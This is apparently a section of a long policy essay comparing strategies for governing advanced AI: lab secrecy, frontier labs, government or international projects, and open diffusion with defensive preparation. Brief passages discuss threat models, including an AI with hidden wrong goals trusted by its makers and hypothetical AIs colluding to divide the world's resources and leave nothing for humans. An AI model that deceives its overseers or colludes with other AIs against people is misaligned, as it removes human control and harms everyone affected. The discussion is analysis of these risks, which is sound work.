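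The post also describes a drawback of secrecy for any organisation that can't fully trust its staff. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency, American intelligence agencies began requiring staff to work in pairs when opening sensitive files. They probably also turned away recruits they would otherwise have hired. The post says it would be good if fear of leaks also slowed down secretive and unsafe AI projects. A careful project with secrets to keep would have the same problem, and a small one would find it harder to spare a second person.

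In November 2018, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced a formal policy of keeping its research private by default. Staff would publish a result only if they decided there was a good reason to. The reason for secrecy was still that MIRI's research might help someone else build a dangerous AI. The new policy also let researchers follow an idea without first working out whether it was safe to share.

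The policy had the drawbacks that critics had expected of secrecy. Donors and recruits had to take the work on trust, and other researchers could not correct it or build on it. A group might accept these drawbacks if it is right about the problem, but secrecy would also make it slower to find out if it were wrong.

Two years later, Soares wrote that the main research effort behind the policy had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their priority. The problem may have been too hard, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. The episode also isn't good evidence that a small group can keep valuable secrets, because MIRI had not found the theory a thief would have wanted most.

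MIRI gave up on its plan to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and in 2024 MIRI's main goal became an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI. It had concluded that research on controlling such systems was very unlikely to succeed in time. By then the leading models belonged to companies with thousands of times its budget, so MIRI could not have kept the technology from careless people by withholding its own ideas.

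### Becoming large enough to matter

Other people who shared some of Yudkowsky's fears drew a different lesson from the cost of AI. They thought a careful group should raise enough money to work on the most capable models, and use its position to influence everyone else. Yudkowsky had suggested something close to this in 2013, when he wrote that a "nice" project might gain a large enough research advantage over its less careful competitors to win outright later. It would need the best researchers or the most computing power, depending on whether good ideas or hardware mattered most.

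OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that, once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all". Contrary to Yudkowsky's advice about secrecy, they planned to publish most of their work. OpenAI's 2018 charter was more cautious about publication and more explicit about the need to compete, stating that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

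The charter also promised that if another careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would remove one reason for two careful laboratories to rush. It would do nothing about a careless rival, and OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that some safety research has to use the most capable models, because small ones don't have the same abilities or problems. It says this work needed "an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety". The founders also hoped that a successful laboratory could set standards that its competitors would feel pressure to match, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

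Some evidence suggests that this kind of influence works. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government was also asking companies for their safety policies before its international summit that November. Publishing a policy also costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model to comply with it.

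This strategy is less ambitious than Yudkowsky's. A laboratory can influence its competitors without controlling what they build or having a decisive strategic advantage. The founders could therefore have been right to start their companies even if the sceptics are right about control. Critics can reply that another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry, so the safety research has to be valuable enough to make up for the lost time.

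Caution also shrinks a lead. Yudkowsky expected a careful project to hold back some kinds of self-improvement until it could verify they were safe, and called this "a significant handicap" even for a team with better researchers or more hardware. Suppose two laboratories double their capability every four months, and the careful one is four months ahead. If safety work slows the careful one to a doubling every six months, its rival catches up after a year.

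Anthropic gave up part of a lead in this way in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the commercial race by some months, but the race began when OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT.

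## The case for putting governments in charge

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and a competitor started the race anyway. A government could have ordered both companies to wait. It can also do things that no company can, such as imprison people who leak secrets or station soldiers at a data centre. Some people therefore think that even the richest AI laboratories are too small to govern a transformative technology, and that only a state can do it.

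### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of this case comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would exist by the end of the decade. He expected the American government to take charge before then, writing that "no startup can handle superintelligence."

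He worried most about a theft just before AI could do AI research without human help. A rival state that copied the model then could have it improve itself, and might catch up even from years behind. He also thought that stealing a laboratory's algorithmic secrets could help a thief as much as having ten or a hundred times more computing power. Thousands of people across the laboratories knew such secrets, and hardly anyone had checked their backgrounds.

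Private firms can keep some secrets. Aschenbrenner gave the example of trading firms such as Jane Street, whose staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation but apparently don't. He thought laboratories could probably reach that standard and stop ordinary industrial espionage. But a state that made theft its top priority could spend billions and assign thousands of people to it. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably get the models' weights even if private laboratories undertook a crash programme to improve their security. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

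Competition also discourages laboratories from improving their security. Suppose strict security makes a laboratory work 10 per cent slower. After a year it is about five weeks behind an equal rival without it. If every American laboratory accepts the same delay, none falls behind another, and the country keeps 90 per cent of its progress instead of letting spies take all of it. But no laboratory has a commercial reason to go first. Competition discourages safety research for the same reason, because it also reduces a laboratory's lead.

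Finally, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to become the most powerful weapon in the world, and he didn't want a chief executive or a charity's board to command it. He thought the laboratories' arrangements for restraining themselves had collapsed at their first test. He probably meant OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner trusted the checks on governments, such as courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, because they had lasted for hundreds of years. He added that the United States doesn't limit the government's power over nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own.

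Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a prediction that the government would step in, whether or not anyone approved. His case doesn't fully show that it should, because a government could fail for reasons of its own. He admitted that he wasn't confident a government project would be competent. American officials were slow to take the atomic bomb seriously, and Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The full project began only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein wrote to the president.

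### How his predictions have done

Aschenbrenner has been mostly right about technology and money. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. That was probably too low, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone plan more capital spending than that this year, though some of it isn't for AI. He seems to have been slightly too optimistic about revenue. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Those companies mix AI with their other sales, but Anthropic, which sells little else, had a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

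Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight technology and infrastructure predictions that had come true by May, including that electricity would limit data centre construction and that models would soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. He also counted eight political and economic predictions that had failed.

Aschenbrenner's main political prediction could still come true. He expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. As of late 2026, the laboratories are still separate companies competing for customers. The administration has asked Congress for its own AI infrastructure and discussed buying shares in the laboratories, but neither is a national project to build superintelligence.

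He also wrote that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened, because a successful theft may never become public. He was wrong to expect open-weight models to fall a couple of years behind the best ones. They have stayed closer, which leaves a secret project with less to protect.

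Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis. He also warned that leaders who believe superintelligence will decide their country's fate within a few years can justify almost anything to get it first. Many of Kannegieter's doubts about what AI models could do now look mistaken, but his warning about leaders doesn't depend on them.

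### Inside the laboratories

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how an American superintelligence project might succeed or fail. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading laboratories. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators to see how well the sites could resist an attack.

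They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. In their earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and that executives at some laboratories had rejected their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher said colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of their work. Another said that the government didn't really know what was happening inside the laboratories. If these accounts are right, China may learn of an American breakthrough before American officials do.

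Much of this evidence is hard to check, because most of the sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out parts of the text. The sources may also be unrepresentative, since people who worry about security are probably more willing to talk to investigators about it. "Almost certainly" is the authors' judgement, and they don't say how they would know if a laboratory had kept the spies out. But several complaints came from people who were describing their own employers and had little to gain from exaggerating.

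Harris and Harris wanted the United States to prepare for a national project, but they doubted it could simply take over what the companies had built. American data centres depend on Chinese parts, some of which spies could use for surveillance or sabotage. Posting soldiers around a data centre would not protect it from compromised parts already inside. Replacing the suppliers would take years, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan.

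Harris and Harris had two further doubts that better security wouldn't remove. Superintelligence may be impossible to control, which would make it useless as a weapon and dangerous to its owner. If somebody could control it, that person might gain more power than the existing checks on government can handle. Harris and Harris wanted something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. They thought a proper chain of command still had to be built, whereas Aschenbrenner treated it as something governments already have.

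### Ownership, partnership and licensing

Government control of a company doesn't require public ownership, nor does it follow from owning a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump administration officials have also held early talks about federal stakes with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked the president's supporters for liking this idea after years of calling Democrats socialists. A stake would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but it wouldn't make the weights harder to steal.

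Others on the left want the state to take the companies outright. Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* on 30 October that a few oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depended on it. Some readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies with public money. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

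That law lets the president make companies put government orders first, but Congress let the law's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Ackerman's plan would therefore probably need a new law, and perhaps a very large payment to the owners.

Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that in late October, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, two progressive Democrats in the House of Representatives, were preparing a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their shares and debts collapse. The resolution could make nationalisation less likely, since rescuing a failing company is one of the most common ways for a government to end up owning it.

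Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories and the companies that own the data centres to form a joint venture with the government, which would direct them much as the Pentagon directs Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The researchers might remain private employees, but they would work under military secrecy. He admitted that companies would still control far more of the technology than they do with nuclear weapons, for which they make parts but are not allowed to possess a finished bomb.

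Under licensing, a company keeps its technology but needs official permission to train or release a powerful model. Independent auditors can inspect the company's safety tests and security, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on its word. Anthropic has drafted a bill along these lines. According to Ackerman, it would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He thought it outrageous to tolerate harm below those limits.

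Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, attacked a much stricter bill that Casar and Sanders introduced in September. The bill would pause work on every AI system trained with at least 10^25 calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and allow the forfeiture of assets from companies that broke the rules. Congress hadn't held a hearing on the bill by early November, when Democrats won control of both chambers. President Trump could still veto it. His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with the companies, which Common Dreams calls "self-policing".

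Aschenbrenner thought licensing could work if AI improved slowly. But he expected decisions during an intelligence explosion to resemble wartime decisions, with the facts changing every week and no time for a regulator to consult anyone. The choice between licensing and a government project therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, as does the value of a small team's lead.

### An international authority

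A national project would still leave other countries free to build the technology themselves. American officials faced this problem with nuclear weapons in 1946. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, produced a plan for international control that year. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was one of its main contributors.

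The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone couldn't stop countries from making bombs. A country could use the same plants for electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to guess what it intended. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, while countries could do safer work under licence. No country would be allowed to run an enrichment plant, so inspectors who found a secret one wouldn't need to determine its purpose. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the local ones would alarm all the others without gaining a monopoly.

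President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that countries which broke the rules should face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. The United Nations commission on atomic energy approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

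Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the original plan might have failed even without them. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, and the plan would have required him to stop while the Americans still had theirs.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar body for AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced general AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes, and the members would share the benefits of the consortium's work. They set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

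The 1946 plan failed on that question, which may be harder to settle for AI. The countries in the lead would have to hand over their advantage, and the others would have to believe they had done so. Controlling chips might restrict AI in some of the ways that controlling uranium would have restricted nuclear weapons. But companies use the same chips for permitted and forbidden models, so inspectors would have to work out what a data centre was being used for, as they would have with a nuclear plant.

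Aschenbrenner's alternative would require less of the leader. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he suggested that the United States build superintelligence with its democratic allies, as it had worked with Britain on the bomb. It would then share the peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own, and promise not to attack them with superintelligence. He compared this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy. But those countries would have to rely on the promise of a government that could easily defeat them.

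### The danger of a secret project

Security was Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project, and strict security means fewer people know what is going on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks this could be disastrous. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it. He expected them to hide general AI for longer while they used it to build something more powerful.

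A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These officials would be reluctant to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI with the wrong goals that its makers believed to be safe. If they made it obedient, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

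He didn't think the government's involvement would solve this. Company leaders who feared that a whistleblower might alert the president could go to him first and explain that they needed his help to keep the technology away from China. The president might then regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway. He noted that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

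Under his alternative, companies would keep the weights secret but tell the public what their latest models could do. They would publish their reasons for thinking a model was safe, let their employees criticise those reasons, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies were using internally. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the models.

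A defender of secrecy can reply that this access would also help rivals, since some of the 10,000 researchers might work for a foreign government or use their access for distillation. Kokotajlo accepted that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thought officials tended to exaggerate the harm. Aschenbrenner, who had also seen part of the problem, wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. By contrast, even the vice-president hadn't known about the Manhattan Project. Senators could stop the president from appointing a crony, but they couldn't do the technical checking that Kokotajlo wanted from thousands of scientists.

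Private companies can also build general AI in secret, so his objection isn't a reason for them to keep control. A government could require publication by law, and Kokotajlo wanted it to do so.

### Political control and innovation

In the R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer objects to state control even when it happens in public. He opposes both outright nationalisation and "soft" versions such as federal stakes and profit-sharing. In his view, an economy discovers which ideas work through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical methods to develop, and they might choose for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, because the government would gain influence over a technology that handles information. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to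 everyone.

Aschenbrenner agreed with much of this and wrote that he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry. He thought superintelligence was an exception because of its military importance, and he expected private companies to develop its civilian uses once the initial danger had passed. Boeing had similarly used what it learned from building bombers with the military to make the 707 airliner.

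Thierer's case is strong against proposals to buy shares, which expose companies to political pressure without making the technology much safer. It is weaker against a project meant to prevent a catastrophe, because competition finds good ideas partly by letting bad ones fail, and that works only if everyone survives the failures. But Thierer could fairly ask when the initial danger would end, and whether officials who controlled the most valuable technology in the world would ever declare it over.

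### One project or several

People who accept a large role for government still disagree about whether to merge the laboratories. A merged project would have no American rival, so it could stop to investigate a problem without losing its place. It could also pool the country's chips and researchers, which might give it a longer lead over China and more time for safety work.

The effect on security is less clear. Suppose that a foreign intelligence service has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into any one laboratory, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets into at least one of four laboratories is 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one equally secure project. Spies would try harder to break into the merged project, but even if that doubled their chance to 40 per cent, a break-in would be less likely than with four laboratories. It would also do more damage, because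 the spies could take everything the country's researchers knew instead of one company's share.

In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at the institute Forethought, asked whether Western countries should have just one project to build general AI. They thought that merging projects would reduce racing among Western companies but might make China race harder. They worried most that a single project would concentrate power, because the people running it would have no equal to restrain them. When several laboratories have similar models, they can expose one another's mistakes, and customers can switch between them. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging would probably do more harm than good.

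Aschenbrenner would reply that elected governments restrain their armies without needing several armies to check one another. Restraining a superintelligence project in the same way depends on courts and legislators being able to understand what it is doing and still stop it once superintelligence has made other weapons obsolete. Competition isn't a dependable restraint either, because one company could pull so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it.

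A government could get some of the benefits of merging the laboratories by requiring them all to meet the same security standard. No company would then fall behind its competitors by complying, and no single group would hold all of the technology. But if Aschenbrenner's expert is right, a determined state would probably still steal the weights of a company that met a demanding standard.

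## The case for letting the technology spread and building defences

If a determined state can steal the weights of even a well-guarded company, it may be a mistake to let everyone's safety depend on one holder keeping control. Some people who accept this want AI to spread, because a few people can't use a technology to rule the rest if everybody has it. Others would prefer to keep dangerous capabilities scarce but don't expect to succeed, so they want society to prepare for the day when anyone can have them. If somebody found a way to slow the spread, the first group would object, while the second would use the extra time to prepare.

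### Openness as a check on power

In 2000 Bill Joy, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, called for an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology from the top, much as governments had tried to control nuclear weapons. The futurist Jamais Cascio debated him that April. He recalls in *Open the Future*, an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, that he proposed openness instead.

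Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used a similar idea to criticise the Singularity Institute. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that anyone who designs or pays for a superhuman AI is acting on behalf of all humanity, because the results will affect everyone. People who act for others are often tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection is transparency, which Hibbard thought included publishing the AI's design.

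Hibbard found the institute's politics puzzling because it wanted strict constraints on how people built AI, which only governments could enforce, yet Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He also doubted Yudkowsky's hope of proving that an AI would stay friendly as it rewrote itself. Even if such a proof were possible, it might contain mistakes, and publishing is the best way for mathematicians to find them.

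Malicious or incompetent people could also use a published design. Hibbard replied that competent people with good intentions would have to outcompete them and use their own AIs to stop the harmful ones. He expected democratic governments to win because they had far more resources than anyone else and AI would improve gradually enough for them to respond. His plan for openness therefore still needs a powerful state to deal with people who misuse published designs.

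Hibbard accepted that secrecy had arguably helped with nuclear weapons, but he thought AI was different. An elite that uses nuclear weapons destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, which gives it reason to hold back, whereas one that uses AI selfishly can keep the wealth and become more powerful. His evidence that openness works came from his own software, including Vis5D, a program for displaying three-dimensional data that he released in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true. But hardly anyone would want to misuse a program like that, so his experience is weak evidence about AI.

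*The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, a LessWrong post, even counted on leaks to help prevent a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top. Its author feared that the first group to build general AI might become that decision-maker. If developers refused to share their work, hackers or insiders might release it before anybody's lead grew too large. Richard had warned the institute about much the same leaks because he thought they would lead to disaster.

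Commenters on the post pointed out that a single group could defeat the plan by reading everyone else's work and keeping its own private. They also doubted that having several AIs would protect people. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal was paperclips and another whose only goal was stamps. The two could agree to divide the world's resources and leave nothing for humans.

Defenders of open-weight models now usually make a less dramatic case. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if many products rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all,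 much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

### The slow costs of secrecy

Hibbard feared that secrecy would corrupt the people in charge of AI. Arthur Kantrowitz had argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy also makes people worse at developing technology. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that this information would also help adversaries, but he thought an open society would gain more from openness than it lost.

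Researchers in open science argue about mistakes at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project, powerful people would rather not correct mistakes that would embarrass them. Kantrowitz thought that political strength, not evidence, usually settled disputes in secret projects. Secrecy also hides waste and delay, so the people responsible for them have a reason to keep the project secret.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work well for a short period because its harms build up over time. The Manhattan Project recruited scientists who had formed their habits in open research, and the war discouraged them from abusing secrecy to advance their careers. He was convinced that the project would have gone very differently if the United States had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy.

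Kantrowitz gave few examples, and some organisations seem to contradict him. The National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. It probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop good products in secret. The harm secrecy does to an organisation may stay steady instead of growing. If he was right that it grows, though, secrecy would suit a team that needs a lead of a few months much better than one that wants a permanent monopoly.

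### Bostrom's mixed verdict

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined whether openness would make advanced AI safer, considering its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

His main worry was a race between laboratories. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader can't be far ahead. A careful laboratory could then lose its lead by spending six months on final safety work, or by using a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

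More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is careless. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three competitors and 88 per cent with twenty. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Should AI Be Open*, which the Future of Life Institute republished. He imagined a Dr Good who discovers how to build a superintelligence and publishes the method, but waits to build one until she has made it safe. A Dr Amoral downloads her work and immediately switches on his own superintelligence.

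Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits. But if everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, so people who are already rich and powerful keep their advantage. Openness would help a small organisation more if the last step in development were a new insight it could add to everyone else's published work.

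Bostrom also thought that a world with many powerful AIs could be dangerous. Engineering a destructive microorganism might become cheap while protecting against it remained extremely expensive. The more people who could make one, the more likely somebody would be to release it. The AIs might also fail to keep one another in check, because they might all have the same flaw if laboratories copied the same published code.

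People find it easier to deceive themselves about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, so openness could help safety work by letting outsiders correct them. But safety researchers would probably publish much of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness might speed up other AI research more than safety research.

Bostrom therefore judged each kind of openness separately:

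| What a laboratory shares | Likely effects | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful products spread faster and monopoly becomes less likely, but the race gets closer | Probably good in the near term, potentially dangerous as advanced AI approaches |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can find mistakes and other laboratories can copy good methods | Good, unless it reveals too much else |
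| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare and governments can see when to intervene, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust the laboratory and cooperate | Generally good |

A laboratory could publish its code now and stop later, but if it can stop whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share the most valuable technology.

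The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want powerful AI quickly, in case it can save them. Someone who cares equally about future generations should worry more about a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing. Bostrom thought such a person had an especially strong reason to oppose sharing code near the end of the race to develop AI, because sharing would make the race closer.

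### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, thinks society should prepare for the technology to spread, even if society would be better off if it didn't. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) was a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

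Her argument depends on the difference between the best model at any given time and a fixed level of capability. Few organisations can afford the computing power to train the best model, so a government could watch them all. But once somebody has reached a certain capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which by one estimate cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

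To restrict a fixed capability indefinitely, a government would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller developers. Toner asked readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She proposed using what she calls the adaptation buffer to prepare defences. The buffer begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, or already exists in the best models, and ends when that capability is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

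Suppose researchers can foresee a capability three months before any laboratory has it, and an open-weight model matches the laboratory's model nine months after that. Defenders then have 12 months to prepare. If they need 18, people are exposed for six months. Better forecasting could give defenders an earlier start, and laboratories could delay the open release. Toner supports both, although she opposes trying to stop diffusion permanently.

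To prepare for cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biological attacks, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

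Her plan is more achievable for a small organisation than keeping control indefinitely. Even if a laboratory loses its exclusive hold on a capability after a year, which the sceptics would count as failure, that year may have been enough to prevent most of the harm if the laboratory used it to warn people and help them prepare.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that severe restrictions would therefore take away a great deal of freedom and gain very little time. But a short gap is also a problem for defenders, since a hospital may need years to replace an old computer system. Kapoor and Narayanan think it should start now rather than wait for a particular model to make the danger obvious.

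Toner is not confident that her plan would work either. Several new threats could arrive together, or somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case, defenders might get no buffer.

### Defending software in time

The bug-finding model from the first section shows how the buffer might work. Suppose its laboratory gives it to the makers of widely used software straight away, and an open-weight model matches it eight months later. The software contains 1,000 serious holes that either model could find. Defenders find 200 a month, so they find them all in five months and finish repairing them a month later. Phones and web browsers usually install repairs automatically, so most of their users are safe nearly two months before the open-weight model arrives.

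A hospital's scanners run some of the same software, but engineers have to check that each repair won't interfere with the machines. If that takes until month 18, attackers have ten months to use the open-weight model against the scanners. They may not need the model, because they can find the hole by comparing the old and repaired versions of the software.

The hospital can still protect itself in other ways. Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to where they interrupt the path from an AI model to harm. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to attempt an attack, as when countries agree to prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and the hospital could begin by disconnecting the scanners from the internet. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. For example, hospitals keep backup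 power, and cities can rehearse restarting the electricity grid.

AI can help defend computer systems that engineers haven't finished repairing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends tools that learn how a network normally behaves and react when something unusual happens. Such a tool might detect that a scanner had started sending patient records abroad.

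Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of software should make people more optimistic. Worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Society responded by improving its defences rather than restricting computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and repaired holes faster. They also used automated tools called fuzzers, which feed programs huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

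This is good evidence that publicly available bug-finders can help defenders. But people suffered a lot of damage before the defences improved, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack security experts. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which helps defenders find flaws in important software, useful but insufficient.

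A president can restrict one company with a single order, but building better defences takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Letting the technology spread therefore still requires a capable government, though one with a different job.

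### When attack is easier than defence

Software is an unusually favourable example of this approach. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers not to assume that what works for software flaws will work for everything else. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model. Critics had borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University had copied GPT-2 to show that it was easy.

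Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a test of whether publishing something helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most have enough skill to apply the discovery but not enough to make it themselves. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new and prompts more people to look for a solution. An effective solution must also exist and be cheap enough to distribute to everyone who needs it.

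Software flaws often do well on this test because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Biological viruses can do much worse, since there is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. Drones are hard to stop because they can approach an oil facility from many directions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. The hospital's scanners are more like those locks than like a web browser, even though their weakness is in software.

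The physicist Michael Nielsen is more worried about attacks that have no remedy. His *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some might be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology people had. An adaptation buffer would help little against these, and the best protection might be to prevent their discovery. Nielsen thinks people will probably find recipes for ruin one day and that superintelligence would speed this up, though he presents this as an opinion he can't prove.

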